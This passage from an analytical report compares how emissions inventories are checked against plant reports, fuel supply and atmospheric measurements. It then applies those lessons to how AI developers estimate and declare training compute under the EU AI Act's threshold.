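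The amount that reports leave out can also change when a limit tightens. Austria estimates its use of fluorinated gases, which are common in refrigeration and air conditioning, mainly from data supplied by a few large importers. Anderl and colleagues, who found that these companies don't cover the whole market, add an expert estimate of direct imports, online sales, cross-border purchases and illegal trade. This estimate rose sharply in 2018, when the EU first reduced its quota for the gases and prices jumped. An official who had reused the previous year's estimate would have missed this increase. A limit on computing could have a similar effect, since it would also make unreported supply more valuable.

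### Plants in different categories

The gap in the German table was largest for natural gas, at 9.8 million tonnes, followed by hard coal at 6.5 million. The researchers' main explanation was that they had counted too many plants as public power stations. Many factories have their own power station, and the plant reports don't always show whether it mainly serves the factory or the public. The inventory may have counted these plants under manufacturing or other energy industries.

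According to Graichen and colleagues, industrial power stations kept moving between the energy sector and industry in the statistics that operators file. Following every move in the national inventory would have made the trends for individual industries almost meaningless, so Germany puts nearly all of these stations in one catch-all category. They produce about 70% of the CO2 from fuel burned in manufacturing. The emissions trading system classes most of them as energy plants, so the plant reports show much lower emissions than the inventory for "industry" and higher emissions for "energy".

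The catch-all category also makes some comparisons impossible. It includes all the fuel the German chemical industry burns, so the inventory has no separate figure for that fuel, and nobody can calculate a coverage rate for chemicals from the published data. Splitting up the category would be difficult, partly because of trade secrets.

Sugar factories burn limestone to make the lime they need to purify juice, so German law counts them under lime production for emissions trading. The inventory puts them under sugar or in the catch-all category. In 2017 they emitted 1.9 million tonnes of CO2, enough to account for most of the difference between two official totals for the mineral industry, both based on the same plant reports.

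When a plant is in the wrong category, one row has a surplus and another has a shortfall of the same size, as with Croatia's lime. Combining the two rows removes both gaps. The EU's table already has an extra row that does this for the whole iron and steel industry, and each country decides which categories to add together. However, a combined row gives less detail and can also hide a real error in one of its parts.

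### Boundaries between sites and products

Even with every plant in the right category, the two counts may divide its emissions differently. Steelworks are the best example. An integrated works makes coke from coal, uses the coke in a blast furnace and burns the gases from both processes for heat and electricity. Measuring each of these flows is difficult, so the operator can calculate a mass balance for the whole site. It adds up the carbon that enters in coal, ore and limestone, subtracts the carbon that leaves in steel and other products, and assumes that the rest became CO2. With invented figures:

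(2,000,000 tonnes of carbon in − 200,000 tonnes out) × 44/12 = 6,600,000 tonnes of CO2

The factor of 44/12 converts a weight of carbon to the weight of CO2 it forms. The result can be very accurate for the site, but it doesn't give the breakdown the inventory needs of how much CO2 came from the power station, the coke ovens and the furnace.

This is probably why blast-furnace gas had a coverage rate of only 56%. Handke and Degel don't explain the figure directly, but in the project's separate study of steel, the researchers found much more use of these gases in the inventory than in the plant reports. They thought the steelworks were burning the difference on site, where a mass balance doesn't record it as a separate fuel.

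Sweden had the same difficulty. Anna-Karin Nyström of Statistics Sweden told the workshop that data from the trading system were not enough to divide a steelworks' emissions between the inventory's categories. Her office also used the companies' environmental reports and contacted the plants. It then checked the results against national statistics on coke, anthracite and the products that left the works.

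German figures for 2017 show that similar totals can hide such differences. Graichen and colleagues found that the plant reports and the inventory agreed to within 3% on total emissions from the iron and steel industry. But the inventory had about a fifth more emissions from fuel than the plant reports, while the plant reports had about 40% more process emissions from metal production, probably because the two counts used different methods to divide the CO2 from blast-furnace gas between fuel and process. The remaining 3% was also mostly due to classification, because the plant figures included some coke-oven emissions that the inventory put elsewhere.

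Shared ownership causes another boundary problem. In Flanders, many large plants that produce both electricity and useful heat are joint ventures between a power company and the factory that takes the heat. Kristien Aernouts of the Flemish Institute for Technological Research said that the trading data put these plants in different categories from the regional energy balance and the inventory. Her team had to move the plants to matching categories before comparing the figures. It also estimated the energy content of some fuels because operators had not always reported it. She acknowledged that these estimates could add uncertainty, but they allowed a more detailed comparison.

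Plant reports and national inventories sometimes count the same CO2 in different places. An ammonia plant captures some of its CO2 and uses it to make urea, which farmers spread as fertiliser and drivers put in diesel vehicles to clean the exhaust. The CO2 escapes when the urea breaks down. The trading system counts it at the ammonia plant, where it formed, and the inventory counts it where people use the urea. Either rule works alone, but a compiler who copied the plant's verified figure into the inventory and left the farm and vehicle figures unchanged would count the same CO2 twice. Herold, Anderson and Jörß (2016), in *Implications of the changed reporting requirements of the Effort Sharing Decision*, compared the two sets of rules and concluded that some of the differences may prevent compilers from using verified emissions directly.

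### Changes over time

The trading system has grown since it started in 2005. For example, it didn't include Swedish rolling mills before 2008. In Germany, the plant reports and the inventory agreed more closely on steel from 2008 onwards, probably because German law had widened its definition of a steel installation. Another extension in 2013 added new gases and industries, including aluminium and ammonia. It affected about 700 German facilities, 500 of which were already in the system.

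Adding up the verified emissions for each year would make every extension of the system's scope look like a rise in pollution. The European Environment Agency therefore estimates what the system would have recorded in earlier years if its later scope had already applied. The plants added later filed no verified reports in those years, so the early part of the series is less certain.

A change in the statistics can have the same effect as a change in the law. Until 2014, the German inventory counted power stations that burn blast-furnace gas as public power stations. The official statistics then reclassified them, and since 2015 the inventory has counted their emissions under iron and steel. This changed the coverage rates for both categories, even though the plants operated as before.

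Court rulings can also change the count. Lime kilns pass some of their CO2 to factories that bind it permanently in a powder called precipitated calcium carbonate. The trading system used to charge kilns for this CO2 as if it had escaped. The European Court of Justice ruled against this in 2017, and kilns may now subtract the CO2 from their count.

The two counts also differ in how past years are revised. A plant's figure for a given year stays fixed once it has been verified and any corrections made, but the inventory office revises its whole series whenever it finds a better method. The gap for 2009, for example, can therefore widen or close many years later, even though no plant has changed its report. Anyone who quotes a coverage rate should state which edition of the inventory it uses.

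Switching to plant data can also force compilers to choose between accuracy and consistency over time. Ole-Kenneth Nielsen of Aarhus University said that data from the trading system had improved the accuracy of Denmark's inventory more than its consistency. The workshop left each country to decide which mattered more in a given case.

### Errors and corrections in both directions

After allowing for coverage, categories, boundaries and changes over time, a compiler may still find plain mistakes. John Watterson, who worked on the British inventory, gave the example of some verified data from UK refineries, which implied that petroleum coke contained more than 100% carbon.

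A tonne of pure carbon produces 44/12, or about 3.67, tonnes of CO2 when burned. Suppose a refinery reports burning 10,000 tonnes of coke and emitting 38,000 tonnes of CO2 from it. That much CO2 contains 10,364 tonnes of carbon, which is more than the weight of the coke. At least one of the reported numbers must be wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. Each could have seemed reasonable to a verifier who looked at it alone. A data-centre log that implied utilisation above 100% would fail the same kind of check.

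Most errors don't break a law of physics, and Watterson warned against rejecting figures just because they look unusual. Some fuels vary naturally, and a value outside the range in the IPCC's guidelines may have a good explanation. He also pointed out that better measurement can make the data look worse. If ten refineries all use the same default emission factor, their data show no spread. When each one starts to test its own fuel, the factors diverge, and the compiler sees for the first time how uncertain the default was.

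Petroleum coke is also the best example of a correction in the other direction. All UK refineries reported to the trading system, so the inventory team could add up their fuel use and compare it with the national energy statistics. The two agreed well for most fuels. But the comparison, together with other research on petroleum coke, showed that the statistics had underestimated the country's total use of it and divided that use wrongly between industries. The team stopped relying on the official figure for this fuel, and the UK inventory now differs from the energy statistics.

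For the same fuel, then, the plant reports contained one error and the national statistics another. The team couldn't assume either source was right, so it needed the details behind the totals to find out what had gone wrong in each case. At the time of the workshop, compilers in some countries had no access to the detailed plant data, and the first recommendation was to give it to every compiler.

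In Denmark, Nielsen's department had full access to the Danish Energy Agency's databases and could compare individual plants, so it could trace a discrepancy to the plant that caused it. It found errors in the verified data this way. After an international review in 2009, it greatly expanded the documentation in its inventory report, and in 2010 it added evidence that it had checked the plant data.

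Nielsen described Denmark's energy statistics and plant reports as perfectly consistent with each other. This consistency saves work but leaves the compilers with one fewer independent check.

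## Checking emissions totals against fuel supply and the atmosphere

Perfect agreement, as between Denmark's plant reports and its energy statistics, is only reassuring if the two could have disagreed. That depends on which errors they share. Each count can be written as the true figure plus its errors:

count A = truth + shared error + A's own error

count B = truth + shared error + B's own error

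A − B = A's own error − B's own error

Any error the two counts share, however large, cancels out when they are compared, as when the operators and the statisticians both used 25 GJ for a tonne of coal that really held 26.

The emissions authority and the statistical office will also share an error if a company gives both the same false figure. A better check uses evidence from people who would have to make the same mistake separately, such as mine owners and customs officers, or from instruments the company doesn't control.

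### Carbon supplied and carbon burned

Inventory compilers have a standard check of this kind, which the IPCC calls the *reference approach*. It relies on the conservation of mass. Carbon that enters a country's economy as fuel must either go into the air or end up somewhere else, such as a stockpile, plastic or ash. A compiler can therefore estimate CO2 emissions from the fuel supply, without data on what each user burned. The usual method, the *sectoral approach*, adds up fuel use by power stations, factories, vehicles and homes.

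The first step is to calculate apparent consumption. The formula in GHG Management Institute's *Basic Emission Processes*, a training course for compilers, amounts to:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − fuel for international ships and aircraft − increase in stocks

Only fuels found in nature count as production, because counting both mined coal and the coke made from it would count the same carbon twice.

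Suppose a country mines 500 million GJ of coal in a year, imports 320 million, exports 70 million and adds 30 million to its stocks. Industry uses 20 million GJ as a raw material, which the compiler subtracts because most of that carbon either isn't emitted or belongs elsewhere in the inventory.

Supply: 500 + 320 − 70 − 30 − 20 = 700 million GJ, or 63.0 million tonnes of CO2 at 0.09 tonnes per GJ

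Users: power stations 520 + factories 110 + homes 30 = 660 million GJ, or 59.4 million tonnes

Difference: 3.6 / 59.4 = 6.1%

Coal containing 40 million GJ of energy entered the economy, but no user reported burning it. A trader may have an unrecorded stockpile, some factories may have under-reported, or customs may have got the weights wrong, and the comparison doesn't show which. For computing, the natural counterpart to fuel supply would be the supply of chips.

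The IPCC describes the two approaches as independent, but they are not fully independent. Both often use the same national energy statistics, and in this example they also share an emission factor, so an error in that factor would leave the 6.1% unchanged. Both also miss coal that goes from an illegal mine to an unregistered kiln.

### The 5% flag

The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) runs automated checks on the inventories that countries submit. One check flags any fuel type whose energy or CO2 figures for the latest year differ by more than 5% between the two approaches. In an older UN reporting table, countries were asked to explain CO2 differences above 2%, according to the GHG Management Institute.

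Some of the flagged differences are very large. UNFCCC's *Report on the simplified review of the national inventory report of Portugal* (2025) lists a difference for solid fuels, mainly coal, of 126.5% for energy and 126.1% for CO2 in 2023, which means the totals based on fuel supply were more than twice those based on fuel use. Because the two percentages are nearly the same, the difference probably comes from the quantity of fuel rather than its carbon content. But Portugal stopped generating electricity from coal in 2021, so the remaining quantities are small, and a modest error can produce a large percentage. The secretariat gives no cause. It warns that its automated findings don't necessarily indicate a fault and passes them to expert reviewers.

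The discrepancy flagged for Estonia has a different pattern. For its solid fuels, the reference approach gave 20.1% less energy than the sectoral approach but 75.5% more CO2, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the simplified review of the national inventory report of Estonia* (2025). The reference approach therefore gave about 2.2 times as much CO2 per gigajoule (1.755 / 0.799). Missing fuel can't explain this. Estonia turns some of its oil shale, a solid fuel, into liquid fuel. A mismatch in how the two calculations subtract that oil might explain the difference, but this is a guess. Reviewers can at least see where to start by comparing energy and CO2 separately.

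### China's missing gigatonne

China has had the best-known disagreement between official totals. Its National Bureau of Statistics publishes an energy balance for the country and another for each province, and the provinces should add up to the country. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, calculated CO2 from both sets with the same method and the same emission factors, so any difference had to come from the energy and production statistics. For 2010 they found:

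| | National figure | Sum of 30 provinces | Provinces higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2, million tonnes | 7,693 | 9,084 | 18% |
| Raw coal, million tonnes | 3,163 | 3,910 | 24% |
| Crude oil, million tonnes | 429 | 441 | 3% |
| Natural gas, million cubic metres | 94,167 | 111,612 | 19% |

The gap of 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 was about as large as Japan's emissions, and coal accounted for 71% of it. The Bureau attributed the gap to provinces using different factors to convert fuels into a standard energy unit. Guan and colleagues tested this by comparing tonnes of coal, which need no conversion, and the gap remained.

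They found most of the missing coal in coal washing and manufacturing, and suggested several causes. Small firms, which mined 31% of China's coal in 2009, often had no energy records or nobody qualified to report them. Some mines that the government had ordered to close had reopened or moved. Local officials, whose careers depended on economic growth, also had reason to report enough energy use to match inflated output figures, but the national government's promise to use energy more efficiently created pressure to report less.

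China's third economic census, which collected data for 2013 from, in principle, every firm in industry and services, later settled part of the argument. The Bureau then raised its coal figures for every year since 2000. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculated in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that the revision added 925 million tonnes, or 11%, to the country's CO2 emissions for 2013. The gap between national and provincial coal figures, 24% in 2012, almost disappeared for 2013. So did a gap between supply and reported use, which had been 7.8% in 2012.

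That supply gap had suggested that the national figure for coal use was too low, but the same check would not have revealed the problem a few years earlier. For 2009, Guan and colleagues give a coal supply of 2,990 million tonnes, from the provincial statistics, and a national figure for coal use of 2,966 million, less than 1% lower. Yet the Bureau later raised its figures for the energy from coal by 12–14% for every year from 2005. If the revised figures are right, the earlier supply and use figures agreed closely even though both left out hundreds of millions of tonnes, probably in part because neither counted coal from the small mines.

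The revision moved the national figure towards the provincial ones, which also weakens the idea that ambitious provincial officials had invented most of the gap. Dialogue Earth's *China's coal consumption and CO2 emissions* (2016) finds little evidence for that idea. But companies with sites in several provinces could be counted twice in the provincial figures, and the coal that provinces reported sending to each other regularly differed from the coal they reported receiving by a few hundred million tonnes. The Bureau hasn't explained how it made the revision, so outsiders can't be sure whether the figures match because the data improved or because someone adjusted the method to make them match.

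The agreement didn't last. Guan, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment to China's recent emission pattern shifts*, again found a gap for 2019. The provinces' emissions added up to 10.88 billion tonnes, 11.1% above the national figure of 9.80 billion. Raw coal made up about three-quarters of the difference.

Fuel statistics can also expose a change in definitions. In March 2026 China reported that its CO2 per unit of economic output had fallen by 17.7% between 2020 and 2025, although its earlier yearly figures had implied only 12.4%. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, calculated that emissions had risen by 1,430 million tonnes based on fossil fuel use, but by only 690 million based on the new official figure. The new measure seems to include industrial processes such as cement-making and exclude fuel used as a raw material. Adjusting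 for both lowers the expected rise to 1,070 million tonnes, which leaves about 380 million unexplained. Either the new definition excludes something else or the monitoring has gaps. China's next report to the UN, due by the end of this year, may explain the difference.

### Measuring emissions from the air

*China burns more coal than previously reported* (Physics Today, 2015) pointed out that scientists' estimates of the total CO2 in the air didn't change when China's statisticians found almost a billion extra tonnes of CO2 emissions a year. Air samples provide evidence that doesn't come from companies or statistical offices. For some gases, that evidence is good enough to show that official reports are wrong.

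The clearest case is HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the planet as much as 14,700 tonnes of CO2. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable. China reported destroying 45% of its HFC-23 in 2015 and over 99% by 2018. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that measures in China and India should have cut world emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but air measurements showed that emissions rose.

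Between 2008 and 2019, the concentration of HFC-23 in clean air rose by about 1 part per trillion (ppt) a year. One ppt of the gas throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,000 tonnes. The gas lasts 228 years on average, so very little breaks down each year. By this rough calculation, the world must have been emitting at least 12,000 tonnes a year, but reports and production data implied only 2,400 tonnes for 2017.

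*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) used measurements from five stations to estimate that world HFC-23 emissions in 2021 were 15,500 tonnes, give or take 800. Countries had reported 2,800 tonnes. Adding the highest plausible amounts from other sources, including other chemical processes and reactions in the air, brought the expected total to only 4,600 tonnes.

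Researchers use *inverse modelling* to find out where a gas comes from, working backwards from concentrations to emissions. *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to measurements from one station, Gosan, which sits on a clifftop on the Korean island of Jeju and samples the air every two hours. The researchers subtracted the background concentration to find the excess carried by polluted air. For each measurement, they released 50,000 virtual particles from the station in a weather model and traced them back 20 days. The particles' paths show how strongly emissions from each area would affect that measurement.

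The computer then looks for the emissions that best fit both the readings and a starting estimate. For one region and one reading, it minimises:

J(p) = (p − p₀)² / 2b² + (hp − y)² / 2r²

Here p is the region's emissions, p₀ is the starting estimate of p, and b is the uncertainty of that estimate. The measured excess is y, h is the excess that each unit of emissions would cause at the station, and r is the uncertainty of the measurement and the model. The real calculation does this for many areas and thousands of readings at once.

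Suppose the starting estimate is 3,000 tonnes a year, give or take 2,000. Every 1,000 tonnes adds 0.4 ppt at the station, and the instrument measures an excess of 2.8 ppt, give or take 0.4. The reading alone implies 7,000 tonnes, and combining it with the starting estimate gives a best fit of 6,200. With ten such readings, the best fit rises to 6,900, because the starting estimate matters less as data accumulate. It always has some influence, so if it comes from the national inventory, the result isn't fully independent of that inventory. Park and colleagues used the same starting estimate for every year, so that any trend had to come from the measurements.

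Park and colleagues found that emissions from nine provinces in eastern China rose from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019. China's own reports imply that the whole country emitted about 300 tonnes in 2018. The size of the excess depends on the method. Adam and colleagues used a revised model with data from the same station and estimated 8,000 tonnes for eastern China in 2018. Both estimates are more than 25 times the official figure. Park and colleagues thought secret factories were a less likely source than known factories whose equipment had destroyed less gas than reported.

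World emissions have fallen somewhat since 2019, but UNEP (2026) still reports a gap of 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes for 2023. Known sources other than HCFC-22 production don't fully account for it. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) addressed the gap again this September in its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026).

Air measurements can also support a country's claims. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, used measurements from three Chinese stations to show that emissions of CFC-12, a banned refrigerant, fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024.

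The United Kingdom routinely uses inverse modelling. The Met Office, the national weather service, estimates emissions from measurements at Mace Head on the Irish coast and at tall masts in Britain, and the government publishes the comparison with its inventory. The inventory figure for HFC-134a, a coolant in car air conditioning, was too high, so the compilers revised their assumptions about how much of the coolant leaks.

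### Where air measurements fall short

A network of stations can check only the regions whose air reaches it. Adam and colleagues attribute 8,300 tonnes of the HFC-23 emitted in 2023 to places outside eastern Asia, but can trace only a small part of that. India reported no emissions for 2021 and 2022, although it has several HCFC-22 factories. Russia reported about as much as China in 2021. No station is in a good enough position to test either country's figures. Even a good station can fail, as Gosan did when a typhoon left it without data from September 2016 to April 2017.

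Fossil CO2 emissions are much harder to check against the atmosphere than emissions of HFC-23, which has hardly any natural sources. Plants and soils take up and release more than ten times as much CO2 in a year as people emit by burning fuel, and the amounts change with the season and the weather. A forest downwind of a city can absorb as much CO2 on a summer afternoon as the city adds. Laboratories can distinguish fossil CO2 from CO2 released by plants and soils because fossil carbon contains no carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon found in living things, but few stations collect air samples for this test often enough. For most countries, fuel statistics therefore remain the more precise way to estimate fossil CO2, and an error of a few per cent in them would be difficult to detect with atmospheric measurements.

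Atmospheric measurements usually can't isolate the emissions of individual sites either. The smallest squares on Park and colleagues' map were half a degree across, or roughly 50 kilometres, and squares far from the station were up to 12 degrees wide. A square can contain several factories. The measurements at Gosan showed that eastern China was emitting far more HFC-23 than it reported, but somebody would have to inspect the factories to find out which were responsible.

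## What developers declare about a training run

Unlike emissions, training compute can't be sampled from the air, so a count of it has to start from someone's records, and the developer has the best ones. The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, how large the model is, and how much data the model was trained on. It can calculate the compute from the chips and the time they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of data, much as a power station's operator can measure CO2 in the chimney or calculate it from the coal burned. If the developer does both calculations, the results should roughly agree.

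### Counting from the chips

In their study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues give the hardware method as:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but looks up the 16-bit speed will calculate about half the correct figure. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations.

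Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit format. If the run had lasted 80 days at 40% utilisation (both numbers are assumptions for illustration), the calculation would be:

16,384 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 6,912,000 seconds × 0.40 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

At 20% utilisation the same run would come to 2.2 × 10^25, and at 60% to 6.7 × 10^25. Someone who knows the chips and the dates but not the utilisation is therefore left with a threefold range of possible totals.

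The method works for any training technique and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design. But it can't distinguish different kinds of work done on the same chips, and it misses work done on someone else's chips, such as when a developer pays to use another company's model. The logs can also become unmanageable. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip.

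### Counting from the model

The other method needs no information about chips. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The computer then works out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass), which takes about four more. The total is:

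training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for it, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% used texts of 131,000. A detailed calculation that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more than the formula gives. The hardware figure above is another 10% higher, but that depends entirely on the assumed 80 days and 40%.

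Counting only active parameters, rather than all of them, affects the result much more than the length of the texts does. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Using all 1 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high and far above the threshold.

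The number of tokens can also mislead, because the formula counts a token each time the model trains on it. One model in the Commission's guidelines trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the formula should use about 10 trillion.

### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask developers for both estimates of a training run's compute and compare them. For 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of up to 2. They treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. The regulator could then ask for the numbers behind each estimate, or make its own estimate from the energy used or a cloud company's records.

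That leaves gaps between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10, which are too large to be ordinary but too small to count as evidence. The study makes this worse by proposing to judge compliance by the geometric mean of the estimates, the square root of their product. Suppose a run really used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer reports this correctly from its hardware but gives only 5 × 10^24 from the model. The gap is a factor of 3.6, and the geometric mean is 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. (The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower still at 7.8 × 10^24.) It would be safer to query any gap above 2 and use the higher figure until the developer explains it. Emissions authorities similarly make a conservative estimate for a plant without an acceptable report.

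The two estimates can also agree for a bad reason. Developers can calculate utilisation from the model itself, by working out how many operations its tokens required and dividing by what the chips could have done at full speed. If a developer puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, it gets:

chips × peak speed × time × (6 × parameters × tokens) / (chips × peak speed × time) = 6 × parameters × tokens

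If utilisation is calculated from the developer's declared token count, everything about the hardware cancels out and the two compute estimates agree perfectly. If the developer has left out a third of the tokens, both estimates are a third too low. Two emissions counts that share an emission factor have the same problem. For a real comparison, the utilisation figure has to come from a separate source, such as counters on the chips, or from the regulator's own assumption about what is normal.

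Calculating training compute in two ways can reveal a discrepancy even when utilisation is assumed. In its guidelines, the European Commission calculates training compute for eight small, unnamed models, six from their design and two from their hardware, but none both ways. One of the two calculated from hardware is a language model with 1 billion parameters that trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the design-based formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the list. It may have used that many, but it seems more likely that the chips ran well below 50% utilisation or also did other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

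Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates would not detect fraud. A developer can easily make the two estimates match by falsely declaring a smaller model, fewer tokens and a shorter run. The regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to check the inputs directly.

### What the Commission accepts

The Commission's guidelines are less demanding than the study. A provider may use either method, or any other that it believes stays within the permitted 30% error, and it doesn't have to supply a second estimate. If it uses different types of chip, it averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, it calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

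That margin roughly matches the study's findings, since two honest estimates at opposite ends of it would differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

Providers must document their method, assumptions and the uncertainty. The AI Act separately requires technical documentation for every general-purpose model, including the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation. Erben and colleagues would add the number and type of chips in each phase of training, the utilisation, and the number of total and active parameters. A regulator that also had the number of tokens could repeat both calculations.

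Unlike the rules for industrial plants, the European Commission's guidelines on training compute don't require an approved monitoring plan or a verifier. They aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Another difference is that plants report past emissions, while a notification sent before training starts has to be based on the planned number of chips and an expected utilisation. The run may then stop early or continue for an extra month. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a first notification when the developer commits its chips, a more detailed one after training and another when the model is final. Only the later figures would be of much use in a compute account.

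### What counts as training

Even a perfect measurement depends on which work the developer has to include. The Commission and the study, both interpreting the same law, draw the line in different places:

| Work | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the final model's parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training |
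| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers | Doesn't count | Counts only if the two models train each other |
| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Here is what the difference could mean for one developer, with invented figures:

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the final model | 8.0 × 10^24 |
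| Generating private synthetic data | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Training a reward model | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Failed experiments | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Safety tests | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Total | 18.0 × 10^24 |

The developer declares 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule, which is over the threshold, but 8 × 10^24 under the study's rule if the synthetic data could also be used to train other models, which is below it. The model would also stay below the threshold if the developer kept one sample in ten and counted only those, leaving out the discarded samples, because the synthetic data would then add 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

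How much the rule matters depends on the training method. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and about 10^11 to learn from that move. Counting only the learning would make the declared figure more than 500 times smaller. Erben and colleagues would count the practice games because the moves depended on what the program had learned so far.

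Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, is at the other extreme. One late stage of its training used pairs of better and worse answers to teach it what people prefer. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training, so including it barely changes the total. Under the study's proposal, developers could skip detailed tracking of small items like this if together they come to less than 20% of the total.

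Some of the excluded work happens during an ordinary training run. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, a third more. The Commission doesn't require developers to count the repeated work, but a counter on the chip would record it.

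### Why declarations add up to less than total use

In the example above, the declaration under the Commission's rule covers 61% of the computation done on the chips, even though nobody has hidden anything. For a real company the share would usually be much lower, because it also uses its chips to answer customers' questions and run experiments for models it never releases.

Outsiders can't tell how large this gap should be unless developers publish how they divide their computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses, in chip-hours, with each entry labeled by type of work and type of chip. In their hypothetical example, 66% goes to research and development that makes models more capable. If the company slowed that work down, the share would fall to 20%, and 51% would go to serving customers.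 An auditor would need this kind of breakdown, and could use it to check a large fall in declared training against a rise elsewhere.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed publishing how AI companies allocate their compute and has given a snapshot of its own figures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor such figures. If it does, these evaluators would resemble the emissions system's verifiers more closely than anything the Commission's guidelines require.

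The research group Epoch AI estimates developers' total computing use from outside the companies. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the estimates cover both research and running finished models, and they count chips under the company that uses them instead of the one that owns them. For example, Anthropic rents some of its computing from Google, so Epoch AI doesn't count that computing under Google's own AI developer, Google DeepMind. Without such a rule, the same chips could appear under two companies.

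Declarations can also include the same work twice. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 10^25 FLOP and makes two products from it, each with another 10^24. The training compute of each product includes the base, so the developer correctly declares 1.1 × 10^25 for both. Adding the declarations gives 2.2 × 10^25, but the chips performed only 1.2 × 10^25. This doesn't matter for a threshold on individual models, but anyone calculating a total has to count the shared base only once, just as inventory compilers avoid counting both coal and the coke made from it.

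When a small model learns by imitating a large one, the Commission leaves the large model's training compute out of the small model's figure. This avoids double counting if the large model has its own declaration. If the developer never declares the large model, its compute doesn't appear in any declaration.

### Errors in outside estimates

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so the public figures are largely estimates by outsiders. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published a record that outsiders can compare with their estimates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26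 FLOP. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP were among the most capable available at release.

Anthropic has given a ceiling for "most" of its models without specifying which ones. The figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A reply there pointed out that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more. The ceiling is enough to show that many estimates were too high, but not to correct any one of them.

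An outsider who knows how many chips a company has might overestimate a training run's compute by assuming the run used all of them. If a company with 100,000 H100s used them all to train one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would total 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If it used only 20,000, while the rest served customers and ran experiments, the total would be 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. News reports and company announcements may reveal how many chips a company has, but rarely how it divides them among these uses.

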